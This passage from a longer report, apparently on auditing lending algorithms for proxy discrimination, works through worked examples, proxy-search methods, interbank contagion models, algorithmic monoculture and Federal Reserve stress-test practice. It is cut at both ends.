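The worst plausible case is an applicant at distance 2 with an income of 1.89 and savings of 1.51. A search by hand would have come close, because an applicant with an income of 2 and savings at their conditional mean of 1 is also at distance 2 and scores 5. Raising income to 2 and leaving savings at zero gives a larger distance, 2.3, and a lower score, 4.

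The expected age of an applicant with an income of 1.89 is 0.6 × 1.89 = 1.13. The lowest score within distance 2 is −5.29, and the expected age there is −1.13. People at the two extremes of the lender's scores therefore differ in age by more than two standard deviations on average.

In the reverse version, if the lender rejects anyone who scores below −4, the most plausible applicant at that cut-off has an income of −1.43, savings of −1.14 and an expected age of −0.86, at a distance of 4/√7 ≈ 1.5. The two searches give the same kind of answer because the worst cases of a linear score all lie on one straight line.

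The search finds the same applicants in populations A and B, so its results are not evidence of proxy reliance. In this example it also adds no information beyond UF, because the expected age at the maximum is twice the square root of UF (UF is 0.32, its square root is 0.567, and 2 × 0.567 = 1.13). The search could reveal more about a model with sharp thresholds or interactions, where the extreme scores may come from an unexpected group.

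An auditor who has repayment records can improve the search by looking for the largest gap between the score and the discrimination-free score, instead of the highest score. PD averages this same gap over everyone. In population A the gap is zero for every applicant. In population B it is 0.6·X1, and its largest magnitude within distance 2 is 1.2. This occurs for applicants with income 2 and savings 1, and for those with income −2 and savings −1, who lose 1.2 points. This search distinguishes A from B and identifies who loses most.

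### Combinations of inputs in a linear model

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search the model itself. A linear model adds up inputs multiplied by coefficients, Ŷ = β1·X1 + … + βn·Xn. They define a component as any part of that sum:

P = α1·β1·X1 + … + αn·βn·Xn, with every α between 0 and 1

The fractions matter because all of one input plus half of another may be a stronger proxy than any selection of whole inputs. A component counts as a proxy if it passes two thresholds:

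- Association: its squared correlation with the protected attribute is at least ε.
- Influence: its variance, divided by the variance of the model's output, is at least δ.

The second threshold excludes inputs that reveal the attribute but hardly affect the output. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already means a correlation of about 0.22.

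The lender's score has these components, among others:

| Component | Association with age | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score | 0.32 | 1 |
| All of income, 43% of savings | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Income only | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Savings only | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The search finds the most influential component whose association is at least ε. At ε = 0.35, this is the component in the second row, and when ε is above 0.36, no component qualifies.

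An auditor can check this by hand for a model with two inputs, but a model with ninety requires an optimisation. Yeom and colleagues treat each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance, with highly correlated variables pointing in similar directions. Components associated strongly enough with the protected attribute lie inside a cone around its arrow, and the computer searches that cone for the longest component. A second search covers negative correlations. If the computer solves both problems exactly, the model contains a proxy if and only if at least one solution reaches the influence threshold.

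The exact problem can be hard to solve because maximising a length is not a convex problem, so a solver may stop too early. Yeom and colleagues also give a faster version that replaces the component's length with the sum of the lengths of its parts. This sum is never less than the true length, so if the faster version finds nothing, the model certainly has no proxies at those thresholds. A positive result may be a false alarm.

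They tried both versions on a list that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the police model, so they fitted a linear model that explained about 80 percent of the variation in the police model's scores. The table shows the largest influence of any component associated with race.

| Minimum association | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
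|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, exact version | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Influence, fast version's upper estimate | 1.69 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

This model passes with both thresholds at 0.05. That is fairly reassuring about the linear approximation, but the fifth of the variation that the approximation leaves unexplained could still contain a proxy.

Their second model failed badly. They trained it to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 census and police variables, none of which measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with that difference. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, so reviewing inputs one at a time would have understated the problem.

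Another component had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output. Other inputs cancelled out most of that variation. It is hard to say in what sense a model relies on a component that mostly cancels out, and I would not treat such a component as proof of harm.

Yeom and colleagues also let an auditor exempt one input that the model may legitimately use. A proxy is then acceptable if it no longer counts as a proxy once the exempt input is removed, and if its association with the attribute is not much stronger than that input's. In the Chicago model, exempting gang membership left no component with an association above 0.033. In the crime model, exempting any one input made little difference, because the other inputs could form nearly the same proxy.

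If the auditor exempts income in the lender example, the search flags savings at thresholds of 0.05, even though savings have zero proxy effect in both populations. If the auditor raises the association threshold to 0.1, the whole model passes in both populations. No choice of thresholds separates A from B, so the search can only find combinations that deserve a closer look.

### The most revealing region of one input

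A squared correlation is an average over everybody, so it can miss an input that reveals membership of a group only at certain values. The capacity test that Sharma built for lenders looks for those values, using the highest share of group members in any region R of the input:

κ = max over R of (group members in R / people in R)

A fixed threshold for κ would be harder for small groups to reach. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence, B, known as a Bayes factor. It measures how many times more common a region is among members of the group than among everyone else. If π is the group's share of the population, the threshold is

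T = B·π / (1 − π + B·π)

With B = 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up 50 percent of the population, 83 percent for one that makes up 20 percent, and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the 3 percent group. Sharma lets the company running the test choose B.

Sharma compared κ with five averages, including mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The comparison used 10,000 artificial records and a group with a 20 percent share. Three of the inputs had the same peak strength of evidence, 19, but different shapes:

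| Where the input reveals the group | κ | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, towards one end | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.57 |
| In one pocket in the middle | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.02 |
| At one rare value | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.16 |

Correlation almost entirely misses the pocket, and mutual information almost entirely misses the rare value. κ is similar for all three inputs, although each falls slightly short of the 0.826 threshold it was designed to meet, probably because Sharma's experiments use a cautious lower limit for each share.

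The test also gave sensible results on the Adult dataset, which contains American census records. Mutual information ranked being born in the United States as more informative about Asian and Pacific Islander race than being born in the Philippines. The regional test flagged the Philippines, where 95 percent of the 295 people born there belonged to the group. It also flagged the Dominican Republic for the race category "Other", because 20 percent of people born there were in that category, compared with 0.8 percent of the whole dataset. Two birthplaces can therefore be equally strong evidence of race but leave different levels of certainty about any one person's race.

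These tests support the claim that averages miss local proxies. They offer weaker support for using κ in lending, because none of the data came from a lender. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the work and has patent applications pending on the methods.

### What searching costs

A search returns the most extreme result, which may be due to chance. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of 10,000 applicants and an input is unrelated to membership. If the auditor divides the input into ten regions of 1,000 people, the group's highest share in any region will be about 22 percent. With 1,000 regions of ten people, it will most likely be around 70 percent.

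This makes it hard to extend the regional test to combinations. Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can each pass separately and still reveal a group when combined. But dividing just three inputs into ten parts each creates 1,000 regions. The linear search has a milder version of the problem. With 90 unrelated inputs and 1,994 records, chance would produce a component with an association of about 0.02. With 200 records, the association would be about 0.2, well above the recommended threshold.

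Sharma's main protection is to replace each region's share with a lower limit that the true share should exceed 95 percent of the time. That rate applies to a single region. Across ten independent regions, the chance that at least one limit is too high is about 40 percent, which matters for inputs close to the threshold. Sharma also ignores values with fewer than 30 records to prevent false alarms, but this hides small groups. In the Adult data, it excluded people born in Cambodia and Laos, even though their lower limits were above the threshold. A simple extra safeguard is to search half of the records and test any findings on the other half.

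Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, which makes regions look more alike than they are. If the estimates average 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, a region where 95 percent of people belong to the group appears to have only 86 percent. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. The correction fails when the input being tested was also used to make the estimate, as a postcode often is.

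The result also depends on how small a region the auditor allows. Take the oldest fifth of the lender's applicants as the protected group:

| Region of income | Share in the oldest fifth | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Top 1% | 82% | 18 |
| Top 0.5% | 86% | 25 |

At B = 19, income passes in the first two rows and fails in the third, even though the lender's model and applicants are the same in every row.

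Bank searches have the same weakness. For the stronger franc borrowers, the worst exchange-rate move within distance 4 was a fall in the franc, which reduced the bank's income slightly. Within distance 6, the worst move was a rise in the franc, which caused mass defaults, so a risk manager who searched only to distance 4 would have guarded against the wrong move.

Even the number of variables in the search can change the worst case it finds. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who examine the same bond portfolio, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310. Both search the region that contains 95 percent of scenarios, and the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. The lender's auditor would see a smaller increase after adding age to the search. If the region still contained 86 percent of applicants, the highest score would rise from 5.29 to 6.24, even though the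 score does not use age.

Breuer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the distance instead of the probability, which keeps the answer at 5.29 however many irrelevant variables the auditor adds. But a fixed distance covers a smaller share of people as the number of variables grows. With two variables, 86 percent of applicants fall within distance 2, compared with 74 percent with three variables and almost none with 28.

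## Contagion between banks and substitution between proxies

So far, each scenario has affected one bank or one model. In a real crisis, one bank's troubles also spread to others, so some supervisors calculate a second round of losses from that spread. Proxies can seem to behave similarly, because when a lender deletes one, another input may take its place. The resemblance is weak for a finished model but stronger once lenders retrain or share their models.

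### How losses spread between banks

The simplest channel of contagion is an unpaid debt. If a bank can't repay what it borrowed, its creditors lose money and may then be unable to pay their own creditors.

Forced sales spread losses even between firms that have no dealings with each other. A firm that needs cash sells assets, the price falls, and everyone else who holds those assets loses money. *System-Wide Stress Test Interim Report* (2026), by the French regulators ACPR and AMF and the Banque de France, gives an example from insurance. In a 2024 European exercise, every insurer had a workable plan for raising cash under stress, but together the plans implied net sales of €306 billion in one quarter, enough to push down the prices each insurer was relying on.

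The third channel is withdrawn funding. Depositors take their money out, lenders refuse to renew short-term loans, and trading partners demand more collateral. In September 2022, withdrawn funding combined with forced sales in the British government bond market. Pension funds had used borrowed money and derivatives to hedge their long-term pension obligations. When bond prices fell, they had to post more collateral, so they sold bonds to raise the cash, and prices fell further.

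Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each bank ends up paying when banks owe one another money. Their condition is

pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σ πⱼᵢ · pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is what bank i pays, Lᵢ is what it owes, and eᵢ is what it owns apart from claims on other banks. The fraction πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts owed to bank i, and the sum runs over all the other banks. A bank therefore pays in full if it can. Otherwise it divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them.

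Suppose bank A owes bank B 10, and B owes bank C 10. A's assets fall to 4, and B has 3 of its own.

| | Own assets | Receives | Owes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Bank B | 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

C expected 10 and loses 3, although it never lent anything to A. B loses its own 3. Together they lose the 6 that A could not pay, because in this model unpaid debts pass a loss along without adding to it. The total grows if a bank also has to sell assets quickly. If B could get only 2 for its assets, it would pay 6 and C would lose 4.

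This case is easy because the debts run in a line. When they run in a circle, what A can pay depends on what C pays, which depends on what A pays. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and is unique under mild conditions. Their algorithm starts with every bank paying in full, finds the banks that can't, reduces their payments, and repeats until no new bank fails.

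The exceptions are cases like two banks that owe each other 10 and own nothing else. Both could pay 10, or 5, or nothing. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), adopts the rule that payments can't start without money from outside, and shows that every system has exactly one solution under this rule.

### A system-wide stress test

Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test*, added a second round to the European test. Their model, built at the European Central Bank, covers 96 banks and 21,000 investment funds, with insurers grouped by country. It first calculates the direct losses from the scenario, and then repeats these steps:

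1. Firms that lent to a defaulter take their losses.
2. Firms with spare cash lend to firms that are short of it.
3. Firms that are still short cash in their fund shares or sell assets, and prices fall.
4. The model checks for new defaults. A bank defaults if its common equity tier 1 ratio drops below 4.5 percent or if it runs out of liquid assets.

The loop stops when a further round adds almost no losses. The scenario lowered the banks' average capital ratio by 239 basis points, and the second round lowered it by another 29, making the decline 12 percent larger. Most of the extra loss came from investment funds that sold securities to pay departing investors.

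Contagion therefore had a modest effect in this test, smaller than that of some assumptions behind the estimate. Banks reported hedges against about 20 percent of their market risk. If that figure were 10 percentage points lower, they would lose another 40 basis points, more than they lost in the whole second round.

The model also has to assume how firms behave, whereas other supervisors have asked the firms themselves. For its *System Risk Stress Test* (2026), the Australian regulator APRA had the four major banks and six large pension funds work through the same crisis. The banks modelled an average loss of funding of about 15 percent, or A$170 billion, and all of them survived. APRA warns against adding these results together, because each bank assumed that it alone was facing a run. The more useful finding was that most of the funds initially expected banks to buy back certain short-term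 debt on request, but under stress the banks refused most such requests for debt that investors had just converted from deposits. The Bank of England (2024) found a similar mismatch in an exercise with around 50 firms, many of which were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make.

### Why a finished model has no second round

A's default causes B's loss, but income and savings are separate inputs to the lender's model, and changing one does not change the other. When the auditor raises income by 1 and savings by 0.5, the 0.5 is the average difference in savings between people whose incomes differ by 1. The model then calculates 2·X1 + X2 once. An auditor who ran a second round, raising income again because savings had risen, would count the same correlation twice.

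The correlation has a different effect when the lender refits the model. Suppose an audit flags income as a proxy for age, and the lender deletes it and predicts repayment from savings alone. People whose savings are 1 above average have incomes 0.5 above average and are 0.3 older, so savings pick up part of the weight of whatever is missing. The new coefficient on savings is

Population A: 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

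Population B: 1 + 1.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 2

The lender's score is again the same in both populations, this time 2·X2. To find how much of the coefficient of 2 stands in for age, the auditor regresses repayment on savings and age, then multiplies the coefficient on age by 0.3. The auditor uses the result to calculate PD, the normalised distance from the nearest score free of proxy reliance.

| | Population A | Population B |
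|---|---|---|
| Repayment predicted from savings | 2·X2 | 2·X2 |
| Repayment predicted from savings and age | 1.70·X2 + 0.99·Z | 1.49·X2 + 1.69·Z |
| Proxy part of the savings coefficient, before | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy part of the savings coefficient, after | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| PD before | 0 | 0.051 |
| PD after | 0.022 | 0.064 |

In population A there was no proxy reliance to remove, and deleting income created some. Age has become useful to the lender because it is correlated with income, which the model no longer uses. An applicant whose savings are one standard deviation below average now loses 0.30 points because low savings suggest youth. The lender could defend this as an indirect estimate of income, which it was always allowed to use, but the applicant loses those points even if they are old and well paid.

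The rise in population B is partly due to the scores being less spread out than before. The typical gap between an applicant's score and the nearest admissible one falls from 0.6 points to 0.51, but this is a larger share of the spread.

The deletion lowers UF, the share of the score's variance that age explains, from 0.32 to 0.09, so a lender that looked only at disparity would consider it a success. But most of that fall comes from discarding legitimate information. The deletion raises the mean squared error of the lender's predictions by 3, whereas switching to the discrimination-free score in population B would have raised it by 0.36 and brought PD down to zero.

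The result also depends on which input the lender deletes. If it deleted savings instead, PD in population A would stay at zero, since savings add no information about age once the lender knows income. Substitution also requires refitting the model. If the lender removed income from the formula without refitting, the coefficient on savings would stay at 1 and PD would be zero in both populations, although the score would predict repayment even less well.

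With two inputs the damage is easy to trace. With hundreds, the remaining inputs can reproduce almost everything that the deleted one contributed, as Yeom and colleagues found when they exempted single inputs from their crime model. Gillis, in *The Input Fallacy*, argues on these grounds that excluding inputs gives false hope of a non-discriminatory algorithm, and that regulators should test what the algorithm produces. The arithmetic above supports the first half of that argument. It is less kind to the second if the test measures only disparity, which improved while proxy reliance appeared where there had been none. (A lender can also adjust an input instead of removing it.)

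### Decisions that change later data

A lender's decisions can also change the data it uses next time. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes several such feedback loops. In one, the borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. In another, the lender's decisions determine which cases the next model learns from. This loop would disappear if the lender recorded every applicant's outcome regardless of its decision, but Gillis points out that lenders observe default only among people who received a loan.

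For the first loop, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a simple rule. An approved applicant's score goes up by a fixed amount after repayment and down by a fixed amount after default, while a rejected applicant's score doesn't change. With invented amounts of +10 and −30, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 75 percent:

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0

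A lender that charges enough interest may profit from borrowers who are much less likely to repay. A well-intentioned lending policy can then backfire. In a hypothetical case in *FairSense* (2025), a bank tries to narrow the gap between two groups by approving more applicants from the group with lower credit scores, and over time that group's scores fall further.

In the invented lender's case, such a loop can widen the score gap between older and younger applicants without raising either measure. Suppose the lender approves everyone with an above-average score, and each loan helps the borrower build a business that adds 0.5 to savings. Older applicants get more of the loans. When the same people apply again, a difference of one standard deviation in age goes with a difference of about 1.6 in score, up from 1.5. UF stays at 0.32 because the loans have spread out everybody's scores. In population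 B, PD falls from 0.051 to 0.044 for the same reason, although the proxy part of income's coefficient is still 0.6. An auditor who checks a model repeatedly should therefore also record the gap in points.

The size of these effects at real lenders is largely unknown. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender that repeatedly retrains its model and sees outcomes only for people it has accepted. The starting credit scores come from real American data, but the simulation has to assume how strongly scores respond to the model. It tests three strengths, the largest three times the smallest. Such simulations show that a feedback loop can occur, but an auditor would have to follow real borrowers from one loan to the next to find out whether one had.

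### One model at many firms

There is evidence from real decisions for another process, algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same model or vendor. A person whom the model underrates may then be rejected everywhere, since each firm gets much the same assessment. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that sharing even components, such as training data, would make outcomes more alike.

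Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* with records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the algorithms recommended against 41.8 percent of applications. If four such decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people would fail all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The observed rate was 10 percent, though the 3 percent estimate is rough because rejection rates vary between positions. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent failed every time, which is also more than chance would produce.

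Very few of these people were assessed by the same model twice. The models mostly differed between employers, but they used results from the same games, and an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days. Shared inputs were therefore enough to make the decisions similar.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is less informative than it seems because the researchers made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, and some of those who failed everywhere may have been weak candidates for every job they tried.

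A simulation partly resolves this doubt. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for everything. But if applicants chose among positions connected to those they had applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

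The study is weaker evidence about proxies. At 10.6 percent of positions, the algorithms recommended Black applicants less than four-fifths as often as the most favoured group, and the shortfall was statistically significant. The gap was smaller across all positions, where the algorithms recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The games don't ask about race, so proxy reliance could explain the gaps. But the records don't include how people later performed in the job, so nobody can separate proxy reliance from a legitimate difference.

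Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture shuts more people out. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With three candidates and two firms that hire in turn, each candidate's chance of missing out is also the same either way. If the firms share one random ranking, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, that candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also one in three. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct.

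Their argument is convincing when the number of places is fixed, but a lender usually approves everyone above a cut-off, and one lender's approval doesn't use up another's loan. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed cut-offs, people have a better chance of being accepted somewhere when algorithms differ. If five lenders each reject 30 percent of applicants independently, all five refuse about one applicant in 400. If they share a model and a cut-off, all five refuse the same 30 percent.

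Differences between models also limit how much one bad proxy can hurt a person. Suppose an applicant in population B has an income one standard deviation below average and savings half a standard deviation above. The guess about age lowers this applicant's score by 0.6 points at a lender that uses the original score and raises it by 0.25 at a lender that uses savings alone. If both lenders buy the original score from the same vendor, the applicant loses 0.6 points at each.

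Banks that share a vendor are like banks that hold the same bonds. One fault hits them all at once, even though none passes its problems to another. Financial supervisors have begun to worry about this for their own reasons, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common AI technologies and providers are deepening the connections across the financial system. A default on a loan that one lender should never have made is closer to true contagion, because it enters the borrower's credit file, which every other lender's model then uses.

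### What a network model would need

An auditor could in principle trace these effects with a model like the one that Grassi and colleagues built for banks. Each part of theirs would need a counterpart:

| In the bank model | In a proxy audit |
|---|---|
| Who has lent to whom, and who holds which assets | Which firms each person applies to, and which models and inputs those firms share |
| The capital ratio at which a bank defaults | The score at which each firm rejects an applicant |
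| How far prices fall when firms sell | How far a loan, a default or a refusal changes a person's later data |
| Repeated rounds until losses stop | Each firm's schedule and method for retraining |

Bommasani and colleagues showed that the first row is feasible by counting how many applicants each pair of models had in common, the hiring equivalent of a table of interbank debts. They could do this because one vendor gave every applicant a single identifier. Bank supervisors can order every bank to report its exposures, but an outside auditor has no such power over competing vendors.

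The third row is the largest gap, because the simulations described above assume those numbers. Like any audit for proxy reliance, this one would also need each person's protected attribute and eventual outcome. In the pymetrics data, 62 percent of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups studied.

Eisenberg and Noe proved that the payments in their model converge to a solution. Repeated retraining has no such general guarantee, because if people's data respond strongly enough to each new model, the next model may reverse what the last one did. An auditor would then have to report a range of paths instead of one result.

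Lending may be the easiest place to try this, because credit bureaus already track borrowers across lenders. American credit files include a date of birth, which would be enough to examine the invented lender's problem with age, but they do not record race.

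## Common tests, pass marks and disclosure

The Federal Reserve puts every large bank through the same test and uses the results to help set capital requirements. It also now publishes the models behind the test. Proxy audits have no comparable arrangements. Some of the Federal Reserve's would transfer well, but others work only because the subject is bank capital.

### One model for every bank

The Fed's principle is that "two firms with the same portfolio receive the same results for that portfolio". A bank that manages its loans unusually well therefore gets no better result. In 2020, five banks asked the Fed to reconsider their capital buffers, and it turned them all down. Goldman Sachs had argued that the models left out information about the quality of its mortgages, and Citizens Financial had argued that they left out its loss-sharing agreements.

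Glasserman and Li (2023), in *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?*, ask whether using the same model for every bank is enough to treat banks equally. In their analysis, a bank's identity is like race or age in lending. The Fed's models don't take it as an input, but a model estimated from many banks' past losses can still use the portfolio as a proxy for it. Glasserman and Li apply fairness mathematics to stress tests, whereas a proxy auditor would use stress-testing methods to check models for reliance on protected attributes.

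They give the example of a bank that has outdated IT and makes many energy loans. It monitors its borrowers poorly and loses a lot in downturns. A model with no data on IT will attribute the losses to the energy loans and overstate the risk at every other bank that makes such loans.

Invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose energy loans are no riskier than other loans at either of two banks:

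| | Outdated IT | Good IT |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of energy loans | 30% | 10% |
| Loss rate, whatever the share | 3% | 1% |

Each bank's energy share varies over time with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A regression that pools the two banks' records finds a slope of

10 / (25 + 100) = 0.08

The numerator is the covariance between the banks' loss rates and their average energy shares. The denominator is the variance of the energy share, of which 25 is within banks and 100 is between them. A third bank with good IT and 30 percent energy loans would get a forecast loss of 2.8 percent, although its true rate is 1 percent.

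In general, Glasserman and Li show that

β_pool = β + Λδ

Here β measures how portfolio features affect losses within banks, δ is the effect of each bank's identity, and Λ is the best linear prediction of identity from the features. They describe the term Λδ as misdirecting legitimate information. The invented lender's score has the same structure. In population B, Λδ is the 0.6 of income's coefficient that stands in for age.

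Their remedy has two steps:

1. Fit the regression with a separate constant for each bank, centred so that the constants average zero.
2. Discard the constants and forecast losses from the portfolio features alone.

The constants in the first step prevent the features from acting as proxies for a bank's identity. Discarding the constants then gives banks with the same portfolio the same forecast, and centring keeps the average forecast unchanged. In the energy example, the slope falls to zero and every bank gets a forecast of 2 percent.

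An auditor can do the same with the lender's data by regressing repayment on income, savings and age and then dropping the age term. In both populations, this gives the same discrimination-free score as Lindholm and colleagues' method.

Glasserman and Li also considered making forecasts statistically independent of bank identity, but concluded that this goes too far. The method judges each bank's portfolio against the bank's own usual range, so a risky bank and a safe bank get the same forecast when each has a typical year.

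Glasserman and Li's own remedy reduces accuracy. In the energy example, it raises the mean squared error from 0.2 to 1. They proved that any linear forecast that treats banks alike and has smaller errors than theirs must be using information about bank identity. That gives a lender good reason to accept the larger errors, but it is less persuasive for a supervisor, because the bank with outdated IT will lose 3 percent, and a forecast of 2 percent could leave it short of capital. They answer that supervisors should deal with matters such as internal controls outside the stress test.

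### The evidence from American banks

Glasserman and Li tested for this effect in public filings from the 35 largest banks between 2001 and 2021. They predicted loss rates from the share of loans that were past due a year earlier, giving more weight to quarters when the economy was under stress. The table compares the coefficient on past-due loans under the two methods.

| | Pooled | Bank effects estimated, then discarded | p-value of the difference |
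|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.009 |
| First mortgages | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Commercial property | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.464 |
| Business loans | 0.208 | 0.219 | 0.040 |

For credit cards, pooling understates how strongly late payments predict losses. The difference is statistically significant for every loan type except commercial property.

The amount of money involved is harder to estimate. Glasserman and Li estimate that the difference for mortgages is 27 percent of the average loss rate, but their calculation leaves out the regression's constant, which moves in the opposite direction. With centred bank effects, the two methods agree at the average past-due rate, so the choice between them matters most for banks far from that average.

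Pooling is a more serious problem for mortgages than for cards. The bank with the cleanest card loans had an average past-due rate of 1.1 percent, compared with a weighted average of 3.3 percent. Pooling would raise its forecast loss by about 0.11 percentage points, which is small next to an average card loss of 3 percent. For the bank with the cleanest mortgages, pooling would raise the forecast by about 0.08 points, but the average mortgage loss is only 0.27 percent.

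Pooling can also make one bank's forecast depend perversely on another's performance. According to the estimates for credit cards, if JPMorgan Chase reduced its losses, the pooled model would raise the expected forecast for Citigroup. This can happen when one bank's loans are riskier than average and the other's are safer.

Glasserman and Li's results show that banks differ enough for the mechanism to matter in practice. But they had only public data, and the Fed's models were still confidential when they wrote, so the study doesn't show that the Fed's own models have these faults.

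### Testing lenders on the same applicants

The Fed runs different portfolios through one set of models. A common proxy audit would have to run the same applicants through each lender's model, because its purpose is to compare the models.

Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), propose that regulators test pricing rules in this way before lenders use them. This is possible because an algorithm can price any applicant on request. In the American mortgage cases of around 2008, brokers had decided how much to add to a base rate, and nobody could examine their reasoning. The plaintiffs instead challenged the lenders' policy of giving brokers that discretion. The paper's introduction presents the proposal as an answer to problems in discrimination law and does not mention bank stress tests.

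The invented lender shows why different lenders' models should be tested on the same applicants. Suppose a second lender uses the identical score in a region where age and income have a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.6. There, a one-standard-deviation difference in age goes with a 0.7 difference in score, compared with 1.5 at the first lender. An auditor who tested each model on its lender's own customers would think the second lender's was much better, even though both would get the same result on shared applicants.

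Gillis and Spiess illustrate their argument with a simulation based on mortgage applications from Boston in 1990. The data record which applications lenders approved but not which borrowers defaulted, so the researchers estimated default probabilities from the approvals and adjusted them to match realistic overall rates. A simulated lender learned to predict default from one set of applicants and then priced loans for another set. Restricting the inputs did little to narrow the price gap between groups and could even widen it.

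They warn that the numbers do not describe real borrowers. The simulation also assumes that race has no direct effect on default, so a well-fitted model that used every relevant input would show no proxy reliance. The simulation is therefore better evidence about disparity than about proxy reliance. If the lenders of 1990 gave some inputs too much weight, the simulated defaults may also depend too heavily on them.

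A regulator can compare disparities using only a shared set of applicants, but measuring proxy reliance also requires repayment records, and the result depends on whose records the regulator uses. Suppose the shared applicants repay as in population B. A lender whose own customers repay as in population A would get a PD of 0.051, even though its score involves no proxy reliance among those customers. If the shared applicants instead repay as in A, a lender in B would get a PD of zero. Goldman Sachs and the other banks objected to the Fed's models on much the same grounds.

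A regulator could avoid this by using a shared set of applicants to measure disparity and each lender's own repayment records to measure proxy reliance. The test for proxy reliance would then no longer be common to all lenders, and a new lender would have no repayment records to use.

The shared records must also contain every input that any lender uses. The Fed can order banks to report their loans in a standard format. But if one lender scores people by their bank transactions and another by their education, a regulator would need both kinds of information about the same people, along with their protected attributes.

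### What the stress capital buffer measures

The stress capital buffer turns a bank's test result into a capital requirement. It is the largest fall in the bank's common equity tier 1 ratio during the scenario, plus a year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. It cannot be less than 2.5 percent.

Take an invented bank whose ratio falls from 12 to 9.4 percent and which plans dividends worth 0.5 percent. Its buffer is

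2.6 + 0.5 = 3.1 percent

With the 4.5 percent minimum, the bank must hold 7.6 percent, plus any surcharge. If it has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer equals $6.2 billion. A bank that drops below its total requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

The test therefore also distinguishes between banks that pass. In a normal year, a bank with a larger projected fall has to hold more capital than one with a smaller fall, even if both stay above the minimum.

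Regulators could have picked a minimum of 4 or 6 percent instead of 4.5, but the number has a clear meaning. For this bank, it is the $9 billion that shareholders could still lose before creditors bore any further losses. People who disagree about the right minimum can at least argue about how large the losses might be.

PD has no comparable danger point. Almost no model will meet the obvious target of zero, because random errors in the data will make its estimate slightly positive. The lender's PD in population B is about 18 times the level that Lindholm and colleagues judged substantial in their motor portfolio.

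Yeom and colleagues, Huang and Hooker, and Sharma apply their thresholds to other quantities, and legal ratios such as the four-fifths comparison of selection rates measure disparity. None of these thresholds is based on what an applicant loses.

An auditor can express the loss in money. Suppose the lender in population B makes loans of $10,000 and lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point for each extra point of score. An applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average loses 0.6 points to proxy reliance and so pays $30 a year too much. People with below-average income overpay by $24 a year on average. If there are 100,000 borrowers and half have below-average income, that half overpays by about $1.2 million a year in total.

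When the lender uses the score only to approve or reject people, the auditor can count changed decisions instead. If the lender approves everyone who scores above average, 3 percent of applicants in population B would get a different decision under the discrimination-free score. Of 100,000 applicants, the lender rejects about 1,500 whom it would approve under the discrimination-free score, and approves about as many whom it would reject.

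Somebody would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable, but 1,500 refusals are easier to debate than a PD of 0.051. A regulator could also imitate the capital buffer and make lenders repay what borrowers lost to proxy reliance. The repayment would rise gradually with the harm, so a small measurement error would no longer decide whether a lender passed or failed.

### The dispute over publishing the stress test

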